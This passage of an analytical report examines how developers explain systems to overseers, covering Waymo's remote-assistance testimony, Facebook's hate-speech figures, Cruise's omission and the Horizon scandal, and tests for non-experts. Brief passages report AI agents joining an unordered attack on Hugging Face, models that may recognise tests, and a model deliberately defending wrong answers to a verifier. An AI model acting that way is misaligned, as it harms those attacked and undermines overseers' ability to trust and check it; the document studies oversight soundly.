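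Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) used the phrase "fully autonomous" five times and did not mention the remote workers. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought them up. In a letter to Waymo and six other companies the day before, published by his office, he had already accepted that remote staff do not directly control steering or braking.

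"The Waymo phones a human friend for help," Markey said at the hearing, as Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, reports. He wanted to know where the friends were. Peña answered that some were in the Philippines, but he had no breakdown of the numbers. "They provide guidance," he said. "They do not remotely drive the vehicles." The car was "always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks", and the guidance was "just one additional input". (The dynamic driving task is the engineers' name for steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to what is on it.)

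The quiz-show comparison is partly accurate, since the car's software starts the call, the worker answers a specific question, and the software can disregard the answer. But a contestant gets only one call per game and can guess if the friend doesn't pick up. A senator who relied on the comparison would expect the car to call rarely and to be able to continue without an answer.

Five days before the hearing, Waymo (2026) had told California's Public Utilities Commission something different about the second point. The commission had asked why Waymo's cars stopped in the street on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but that the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their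 usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the slow answers. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

The two accounts may differ for innocent reasons. The commission had asked about a specific failure, while Peña had a few minutes to answer a hostile senator. Still, anyone on Markey's staff who had read the filing could have suggested asking what the car does if nobody answers, which would have been a better question than where the workers live.

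Whether it matters that a description leaves out the remote workers depends on the decision. Waymo's published comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers cover the cars as they actually operate, including with remote help. A legislator who only wants to know whether the service has been safer than human driving can therefore ignore the workers. But she needs to know about them if she is judging whether a city could cope with ten times as many cars during a blackout, or what would happen if someone broke into the system the workers use.

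### In charge of the driving

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, goes through the testimony phrase by phrase. He first objects that being "in charge" of a task is different from performing all of it, just as a ship's captain is in charge while someone else steers. Peña's denial that the workers "remotely drive" rules out a worker with a steering wheel and pedals, but Koopman thinks a worker who tells the software what colour a traffic light is does part of the driving. Hawkins recalls that Waymo blamed an incorrect prompt from a remote worker when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024.

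Koopman points out that "one additional input" also describes an accelerator pedal. In a modern car, the pedal is one of many signals a computer uses to set the power.

Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo arguably drops from Level 4 automation to Level 2 whenever it asks for help. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within set limits, and at Level 2 a person has to supervise constantly. This seems a stretch, because a worker who answers one question about a stationary car isn't supervising it in that sense. Under the engineering standard that defines the levels, a car can also receive remote advice while operating without a driver.

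He also challenged Waymo to state in writing that its remote assistants are not drivers. Less than two weeks later, on 17 February, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, came close in a letter answering Markey's questions, writing, "We do not utilize remote drivers." The letter gave far more detail than the testimony. About 70 workers were on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. They did not watch the cars continuously, and most requests were resolved before anyone answered. Specially trained American staff could use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo had never used it outside training.

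So Peña's denial was accurate about what the workers do, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that nobody can drive remotely may need someone at the scene to drive it. After a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, and a police officer had to get in and move it, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

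### The school bus

On 12 January 2026, three weeks before the hearing, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

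Every sentence of Peña's testimony is consistent with this incident. The worker gave guidance and did not drive, and the software remained in control. But a senator who had heard "just one additional input" would probably have expected the car's own camera data to override a worker's mistake, and it did not. The public record does not show whether Peña knew of the incident when he testified.

McNamara had assured Markey that the software can reject bad advice. His example was a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The software can detect a cyclist without help, but it presumably requested help with the bus because it could not resolve the question, which left it little to check the answer against. If so, the safeguard is weakest when the car most needs a human. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, though, and five human drivers illegally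 passed the same bus that morning without remote advice.

### How often do the cars need help?

Senator Markey asked each company how often its vehicles request help, per mile or per trip, and how often the human's answer changes what the vehicle does. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to say. The summaries below cover the replies from all but Motional and Nuro. The Aurora entry comes from *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

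| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Answer on how often they help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | The frequency varies, and Aurora is confident in its procedures |
| May Mobility | No | The rate keeps changing, and figures could mislead because companies count differently |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | None; some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | The raw number is "not material", and it is confidential |
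| Zoox | No | None |

May Mobility has a point that cautious software may request help more often than reckless software, so the company with the highest rate of requests doesn't necessarily have the worst cars. But that is a reason to explain the figure, and a senator can understand the explanation.

Waymo's two reasons for withholding the data are hard to reconcile. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests was not material to understanding how well the system performs, but also that disclosing the data would give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. If competitors could learn that much from the figures, a senator's technical adviser could presumably learn something too. The raw number may well mislead, because it includes the many requests that the software resolves by itself. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a human changed the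 driving plan, which would have avoided most of that problem.

Other details in the letter allow a rough estimate of how often the workers help the cars. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer takes 30 seconds and the workers never pause, they can give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles in that time, so this would be about one answer every 3 miles, or three or four on an average trip. If the workers are busy only a tenth of the time, it would be one answer every 28 miles, or about one for every three trips. Both rates are consistent with everything Waymo told the Senate, but they suggest rather different meanings of "fully autonomous".

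A company can disclose how often its cars receive remote help without immediately going out of business. In late 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Waymo's rival Cruise, wrote in an online forum that Cruise's cars were receiving such help 2% to 4% of the time. He disclosed this only after The New York Times had reported on how often workers intervened.

### What the critics got wrong

Many reporters simplified Waymo's testimony in the opposite direction. Hawkins writes that many outlets took Peña to mean that people overseas were controlling the cars. The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* collected the headlines, including one that Futurism changed three or four hours after publication. Someone who believed those headlines would expect that a worker in the Philippines could steer a Waymo into a wall and that a slow connection would cause crashes,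 but the system's design supports neither expectation.

The Autopian then overstated its own reassurance. It cited a Waymo that had mishandled an encounter with a school bus as evidence that no human was driving, arguing that a human would not have made that mistake. The NTSB's account, published a month later, describes a human making that mistake.

Markey's report has a similar fault. It fairly uses the Austin incident to cast doubt on the companies' claim that their software ignores dangerous advice. But it also raises the questions of whether the worker held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, without mentioning that the worker was in Michigan. The NTSB page it cites gives the location. Readers who have just seen two findings about staff in the Philippines will almost certainly picture the worker there.

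The report also correctly describes the delay on Waymo's overseas connections (250 milliseconds) as "two-thirds higher" than on its domestic ones (150 milliseconds). A car at 35 mph travels about five feet in that extra tenth of a second. This would matter a great deal to someone steering from Manila, but hardly at all to someone answering a question about a stopped car. The report acknowledges that no research has established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

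On the day he published it, Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and promised a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). California acted sooner, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 1246, a law on autonomous vehicles, on 30 September (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes and, from 2028, requires stronger support from remote staff.

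Before the bill passed, CalMatters summarized a version that would have required companies to keep enough capacity for the peak number of simultaneous remote sessions, which Waymo lacked during the blackout. That version would also have required "remote drivers" to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Such a rule would cover Waymo's staff in the Philippines only if they count as drivers, so Koopman's argument about that word could affect where the work is done.

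In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo could still cite 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about limits such as the need for remote help. Waymo had been open about this need in a blog post and a California filing, but was less so in its written testimony to the Senate.

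### Sam Altman's comparisons

Waymo's comparison described one part of its system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made broader comparisons when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 and the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025.

| Comparison | What it conveys | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is "a tool, not a creature" (2023) | People decide how to use it, and it has no plans of its own | Software can run a model in a loop, where it takes many steps that nobody chose |
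| It does "tasks, not jobs" (2023) | A person still has to put the pieces together | A job is made of tasks, and models can do more of them each year |
| Fake images from Photoshop (2023) | The public will learn to be suspicious, as it did before | A model can produce convincing fakes for each recipient at almost no cost |
| The printing press (2023) | Cheap knowledge benefits nearly everyone | A press adds nothing to the text that someone gives it |
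| The International Atomic Energy Agency (2023) | The most powerful systems are dangerous, and inspectors can control them | Inspectors can track uranium far more easily than a copied file |
| The internet (2025) | The economic effects will be enormous | How the models fail, and how anyone would know |
| The cost of AI will approach the cost of energy (2025) | AI is a commodity, and the country needs more power stations | One kilowatt-hour is as good as another, but a cheap answer may be wrong |

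Altman qualified some of these comparisons. He said that AI fakes would be like Photoshop "on steroids". When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb, Altman said it could be like the press if people worked at it. He also acknowledged the risks in 2023, telling the senators that the technology could go "quite wrong".

The description "a tool, not a creature" has held up least well over time. It was a sensible correction in 2023, when many people tended to treat a chatbot as a person and GPT-4 mostly answered whoever was typing. A legislator who still relied on it in July 2026 would not have expected hundreds of OpenAI's agents to join an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered. Thinking of the agents as creatures would have made the attack easier to foresee, but it would also have suggested that they felt hunger and fear and wanted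 to survive, and the incident gives no evidence of that.

The seven comparisons are mostly about what AI will do to society and what Congress should do about it. A senator could not learn from any of them how a model produces its output, or why the engineers who built it cannot predict its behaviour in a new situation. Altman's comparisons changed between the hearings along with his policy recommendations. In 2023 he recommended an agency to license the most capable models, and the nuclear comparison supported that. In 2025, when the committee was concerned about competition from China, he called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous", and his main comparison was with the internet, which grew up in the United States under light regulation. He may simply have changed his mind, as many people did in those two years, but a committee that adopts a witness's comparison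 tends to adopt his policy too.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, also used a comparison at the 2023 hearing. He said that companies had built machines like bulls in a china shop, powerful and hard to control. A bull's damage is immediate and visible to everyone, but Marcus's main worries included false statements that sound right, which a senator expecting obvious damage would not notice.

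### Facebook's 95%

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a House committee in March 2021 that AI, rather than people, removed more than 95% of the hate speech that the company took down. The company published a similar figure, the "proactive rate", every quarter. Zuckerberg's figure covered only the hate speech that Facebook took down, but listeners could easily take it to mean that AI catches 95% of all hate speech on the platform.

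Later that year Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and The Wall Street Journal thousands of pages of internal documents. In some of them, Facebook staff estimated that the company acted on only about 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. This estimate and the earlier figure can both be right, because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 400, or 4% of them.

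| | Messages | Share of the 400 removed | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds them, and Facebook removes them | 380 | 95% | 3.8% |
| Users report them, and Facebook removes them | 20 | 5% | 0.2% |
| They stay up | 9,600 | | 96% |

The 95% figure compares two ways of finding messages and doesn't measure the bottom row, which is what a legislator worried about hate speech most needs to know. It can even fall when Facebook removes more hate speech. If Facebook hired more reviewers and acted on 600 more user reports, it would remove 1,000 messages instead of 400, but the share found by AI would fall from 95% to 38%. If it ignored user reports altogether, the share would rise to 100%, even though it would remove fewer messages. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had cut back on reviewing users' complaints, which made its AI look more successful.

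Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice-president responsible for this work, replied that the company should be judged not by either percentage but by prevalence, the share of everything people view that is hate speech. By mid-2021 this was about 5 views in 10,000, roughly half of what it had been nine months earlier. He argued that Facebook also reduced hate speech by showing doubtful posts to fewer people, which the internal estimates of removals did not count.

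This is a good answer to the charge that Facebook's systems achieved almost nothing. Prevalence is a better measure than the other two of what an average user sees, but it is less useful to a legislator concerned about a particular minority or a country whose language the software handles badly, because an average over billions of views can hide both. The answer also does not justify giving Congress the 95% figure when the company had a measure that its own vice-president considered more important.

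The benefits screener's figure, "right on 97.6% of claims", was at least a percentage of all the claims. A committee could have exposed the weakness of Facebook's figure by asking what the 95% was a percentage of.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. Cruise reported this much in its first public statement and stressed how hard the car had braked.

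It left out that the car then dragged the woman about 20 feet. The car's software had misclassified the collision and, with her underneath, tried to pull over as it would after a minor bump.

Cruise's staff met several groups of officials the following day, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles. By then, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The department later said that Cruise had shown it only the video up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

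Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise had meant to show the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection had interfered with the playback at several meetings. Nobody from Cruise said that the car had dragged the woman, and the officials did not ask because they had no reason to suspect it. The investigators blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, so it was not a neutral expert, though it criticized the company severely. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal regulator, and later paid penalties for the omission.

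Even with a perfect internet connection, this would have been a poor way of informing anyone. The officials had to notice an event lasting a few seconds on video, while expecting to see that the car had responded as well as it could. Mock jurors often miss a flaw in a study unless somebody points it out, and there is little reason to think that officials watching a distressing video do better. One sentence saying that the car had driven on with the woman underneath would have been enough. That fact was also decisive for the question before the regulators. The car may have had no chance to stop before hitting someone whom another driver had thrown in front of it, but driving on with her underneath showed a defect that could recur.

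### "Robust"

The British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, contained no AI, but courts relied for years on its supplier's account of a system that defendants could not examine. The company now called Fujitsu supplied Horizon, and thousands of sub-postmasters used it to run local branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office required the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting.

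The Post Office described Horizon simply as "robust". Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system as well as anyone, gave evidence supporting this claim in several prosecutions. One defendant was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, the defence expert, Charles McLachlan, could not get much of the data he wanted. When he suggested ways the software might have gone wrong, Jenkins could answer that there was no sign of them. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

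A few weeks before the trial, Jenkins wrote an internal note about a fault in a newer version of Horizon. The fault had produced incorrect accounts at about 60 branches. Misra's branch had used the older version, so the fault could not explain her losses. But her lawyers could have used it to show that Horizon made such errors, and neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office told the defence about it.

"Robust" is a useful word for a witness because it has no agreed threshold. An engineer calls a system robust if it copes well with most faults, but a juror takes the word to mean that the computer didn't cause the missing money. Suppose, for illustration, that 12,000 branches use the software, that faults create a false shortfall in 60 of them, and that theft creates a real one in another 60. An engineer might well call this system robust, because 99.5% of branches are free of such errors. Yet the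 sub-postmasters who end up in court are those with a shortfall, and half of them are innocent.

Sub-postmasters had each been told that nobody else had a problem, but they eventually found one another, and journalists at *Computer Weekly* and elsewhere took up their cases. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, revealed that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about and should not give evidence again. The Post Office kept this advice from the people whose convictions it had already won. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the older version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and 38 others.

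Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him, and that he had believed in the system. That may be true, since he had worked on Horizon for years, and the psychologists in Murrie and colleagues' experiment began to favor their side after one short assignment. Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, apologized and acknowledged that the company had known of faults from the start. The case against the Post Office is worse, because its lawyers decided what the courts would hear. An engineer can do as much harm as a liar if he honestly believes that his system works, his employer has a contract to protect, and the lawyers questioning him want a conviction.

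### What exposed cases cannot show

These cases do not show whether developers habitually mislead the people who oversee them, because each case became famous for having gone wrong. Suppose developers give overseers 1,000 explanations in a year. The public would hear of 5 misleading ones if 10 were misleading and half of those came to light, but also if 100 were misleading and one in 20 came to light.

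The list is also biased towards failures that came to light. Cruise's omission was discovered because another agency had seen the full video, Facebook's because an employee copied documents, and Horizon's because hundreds of people had lost enough to sue. A misleading figure that makes a regulation slightly worse has no obvious victim and gives nobody a reason to leak. Exaggerated warnings may be even harder to expose, because the warning can always be credited when the disaster doesn't happen. Cases where an engineer gave a committee a clear and correct explanation are also missing, because newspapers rarely report them.

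Markey's letters are more useful in this respect, because he asked seven companies the same questions without waiting for each to have a scandal. All seven withheld the intervention rate but answered at least some of his other questions, and Tesla told him, to its own disadvantage, that its staff can drive its cars remotely. Seven companies in one industry are too few to estimate how often developers mislead, and a company can withhold a figure without giving a false impression. But the replies show that a refusal that looks damning when it comes from one company can be normal across an industry.

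## Which questions and tests can a non-expert use?

An overseer needs tests she can use when she first hears an explanation, so that she doesn't have to wait for an accident or a leak. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked what evidence a novice can use when two experts contradict each other and she cannot judge the subject herself. He listed five kinds and found problems with each: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

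### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice cannot check many of the statements in an expert's argument, but she can still watch how two experts argue with each other. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first may well know more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them too.

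Agreement from other experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. Suppose an engineer calls a safe system safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 40% of the time. If an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, she should raise her estimate to 67% when he says "safe". If a second engineer who is equally reliable and works independently also says "safe", she should raise it to 80%. But if the second engineer repeats the first one's opinion nine times in ten, whether or not it is right, her estimate should stay at 67%. The same applies to fifty people who sign a letter after reading one company report or one critic's essay.

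Goldman treats degrees and other credentials as a further kind of agreement, since they show that established members of a field accepted the person's methods and beliefs. Credentials are worth little if the whole field shares a bias. He suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Many AI specialists work for developers or hope to, and those who study the dangers of AI need grants.

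An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. That doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since companies may have paid for studies of better drugs. Knowing the experts' interests also doesn't help a novice choose between them when both have something to gain. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, or if she can't tell which ones are. He suspects that this is the usual situation, and it is common at hearings on AI.

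Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. However, a juror cannot look up a witness's past predictions, and a three-month-old model has little track record.

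*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad ways of choosing between experts, assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman took the second way because a novice is unlikely to out-think a specialist. The eclipse example suggests that an overseer can do a limited version of the first. Although she cannot judge a theory of how a language model works, she can often see whether the model did what the theory led her to expect.

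### Questions that need no access

Some tests need only a witness and some preparation. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments and cases that researchers and reporters studied for other reasons.

If a developer uses an analogy, the overseer can write down several things it leads her to expect and ask whether each is true, for example whether the "guardrail" holds against someone who is trying to get past it. This works better than asking where the analogy breaks down, because the developer could answer with a trivial difference, such as that real guardrails are made of steel. Writing her expectations down also guards against the false memories that Blanchette and Dunbar found. She will still miss any false inference she didn't notice making, and the developer may not know the answers to her questions.

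When a developer gives a percentage, a non-expert overseer can ask what it is a percentage of, how many cases it covers, and which group of cases had the worst result. These questions would have revealed that Facebook's 95% and the benefits screener's 97.6% were misleading. The answers can still mislead the overseer if the developer ran too few tests. A system that fails on average once in 100 attempts has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, and its developer could then truthfully report a failure rate of zero. Ordinary tests also give little evidence of how the system behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. To judge that, the overseer needs to know who has tried, for how long, and what their best attempt achieved.

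A single story that fits the facts can feel like the only one, so an overseer can ask a critic, her own staff or even the developer's engineers for a different analogy that fits the facts equally well. She should not simply choose the analogy she finds more convincing, because Barron and Fries's investors could not reliably pick the true story out of two. The second analogy is more useful for finding a case where the two lead to different predictions. For instance, someone who compares a language model to a reader would expect it to write something different after the opening of *Sandman Slim* than someone who compares it to a JPEG.

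An overseer can also compare what the developer has told different audiences. She or her staff would look up the same subject in its testimony, investor filings, customer contracts, court papers and technical documents. Such a search would have turned up OpenAI's footnote about memorization, for example. A difference is a reason to ask a question, but it may be innocent. The documents may have different dates or answer different questions, and lawyers often list every risk they can think of in investor filings. If the developer wants to mislead all its audiences in the same direction, she will find no difference.

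A refusal to answer can also be informative. The overseer should ask for something narrow that the developer probably has, such as a count, and offer to keep it confidential, so that the developer has fewer good reasons to refuse. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance the figure is bad. If companies with bad figures refuse 90% of the time and the others refuse 30% of the time, a refusal should raise her estimate to 43%. If the others also refuse 90% of the time, her estimate should stay at 20%. She can get some idea of how often the others refuse by asking several companies the same question. Senator Markey did this with seven vehicle companies, and all of them withheld the figure.

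### The prediction test

The most direct way to check an explanation is to test whether someone who relies on it can predict what the system will do. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model's answer is that dolphins swim, and its explanation is that all aquatic animals swim. A user who believes this explanation will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

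To run the test, the overseer writes down what she expects the system to do in a set of new cases, once before hearing the explanation and once after. Somebody who doesn't work for the developer then runs the cases, and the overseer compares both lists with the results. She needs the first list because many cases are easy to guess without the explanation. If she was right about 70% of them before the explanation and 71% afterwards, she learned very little from it, however clear it seemed. The developer should not have seen the cases, and some should be cases where a rival explanation would lead to a different prediction.

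*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 28 volunteers. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

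Judging by the volunteers' notes, people did well when an explanation stated a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up question, but could go wrong when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't affect the model's next answer. One volunteer saw that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred how it would judge police officers. An overseer can therefore ask the developer for the rule ("It refuses any request that names a living person") instead of the reasons for one good result.

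Much larger experiments have used AI models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then guessed how each would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

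(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a third of the possible 30-point gain. The explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible gain, depending on the model. That is a real benefit, but it left most of the wrong guesses uncorrected. In 5% to 15% of cases, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

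One of these cases was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The first explanation was sensible, and nobody could have discovered by studying it that GPT-5.2 would not apply the principle consistently, but testing one new case revealed this.

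The models' explanations may also reveal less about how the models work than these gains suggest. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. Similarly, a developer's spokesman who knows little about the system might give a fairly useful account of it just by finding a sensible reason for what it did.

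*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether fluency makes an explanation more useful. Naming the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer raised an AI predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another model turned that evidence into smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points. So an overseer who gets a polished summary should ask for the plain finding behind it. People may respond differently, though, since in the paper's experiment with volunteers, an AI predictor made the same yes-or-no guess as the person only about 60% of the time.

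Running new cases can be cheap for someone with access to the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the process in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) for about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for the numbers a short piece of code could produce. A possible explanation was that the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error, in which case neutral names should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in 1 of 30 with neutral ones.

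Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None improved the predictor's guesses about which changes to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, although similar tools had helped researchers find behaviours that others had deliberately planted. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. If a developer says it has looked inside the model and found nothing wrong, an overseer should still ask to see the new cases.

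The prediction test also has weaknesses. Its result depends on who chooses the cases. In Hong and Roth's experiment, volunteers' accuracy without an explanation ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of follow-up question, so a developer who picked the easy kinds could make almost any explanation look good. The test also measures average behaviour and can miss a rare disaster. A model may answer the same question differently on another day, and an update can invalidate old results. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model recognized it was being tested, which would be a serious problem if it behaved differently as a result.

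### Repeated checks on one adviser

Sometimes an overseer can't run the system and can only question its developer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when a person in this position can rely on her own checks. They adapted the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Their prover is a language model, but the same arithmetic applies when the prover is a company.

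The main example is a conference organizer deciding whether a long schedule is free of conflicts. She lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, draws one at random, and compares the relevant entries with the original records. She rejects the schedule if the check fails and otherwise draws another requirement, until she has enough evidence to accept. Answers that only clarify something may help her choose later questions, but they do not count as evidence, however reassuring they are.

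She can mistakenly accept a false claim or reject a true one. Suppose she carries out 99% of checks correctly, and a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each of those. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong lets the false claim through. It then passes one check with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and five checks with probability 0.505⁵, or 3.3%. A true claim can also fail, because she may misread a good answer or an honest developer may bring the wrong document. If the developer's answers are adequate 99% of the time, a true claim passes five checks with probability at least (0.99 × 0.99)⁵, or 90.4%. The table also shows the results if she carries out only 95% of checks correctly.

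| Number of checks | Accepts a false claim (99% correct) | Rejects a true claim (99% correct) | Accepts a false claim (95% correct) | Rejects a true claim (95% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 2.0% | 52.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 5.9% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18.2% | 0.2% | 45.9% |

All these figures are upper limits. A slightly careless overseer still catches nearly all false claims after ten checks, but she may also reject almost half of the true ones. She could reject fewer true claims by repeating a failed check before acting on it, but this would also give a dishonest developer a second chance.

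Repeated checks help much less when the fault is rare. If one requirement in a list of 100 is broken, a random check has only a 1% chance of finding it, and the overseer would need 299 random checks that all pass to bring the risk of accepting the false claim below 5%. If 30 were broken, she would need only nine. Asking the same question nine times would not give her the same assurance, because a developer who has a good answer to it will give that answer every time. Letting the developer choose the nine checks would not work either, since he could avoid the broken items.

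She must also be able to divide the claim into checks and carry them out. She can do this for "The company tested every release against this list" if the test records exist and she can trust them, but not for "The model is safe," because nobody can write a complete list of the checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no one has measured how reliably people perform such checks.

Their simulations with AI models suggest that questioning can fail when the subject is too hard for the verifier. The verifier in these simulations chose its own questions instead of drawing checks at random. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as verifier, accepted only 6% to 9% of them. On a much harder exam, where Sonnet tried to answer correctly, Haiku's acceptance was not evidence that an answer was right,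 since it accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones.

### Outside help

An overseer who cannot carry out a check herself can sometimes have a specialist do it. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, argues that no judge can master every science that comes up in court, but that a court as an institution can get much closer. He proposes an office within the federal judiciary, staffed by scientists who would decide scientific questions before a trial and testify during it.

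This would give the scientists a lot of power, and a judge who can't assess an expert witness may be no better at assessing a scientific colleague. A legislature could start more modestly, with staff who can turn a developer's explanation into predictions about new cases. The staff would not need to decide anything, and members could see for themselves whether the predictions came true. Staff without access to the system would still need someone else to run the cases.

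Government AI institutes have people who can run these tests, but a developer can decline to submit its model, as Anthropic did in Britain. A developer can also refuse independent evaluators, who may depend on its goodwill for their next investigation.

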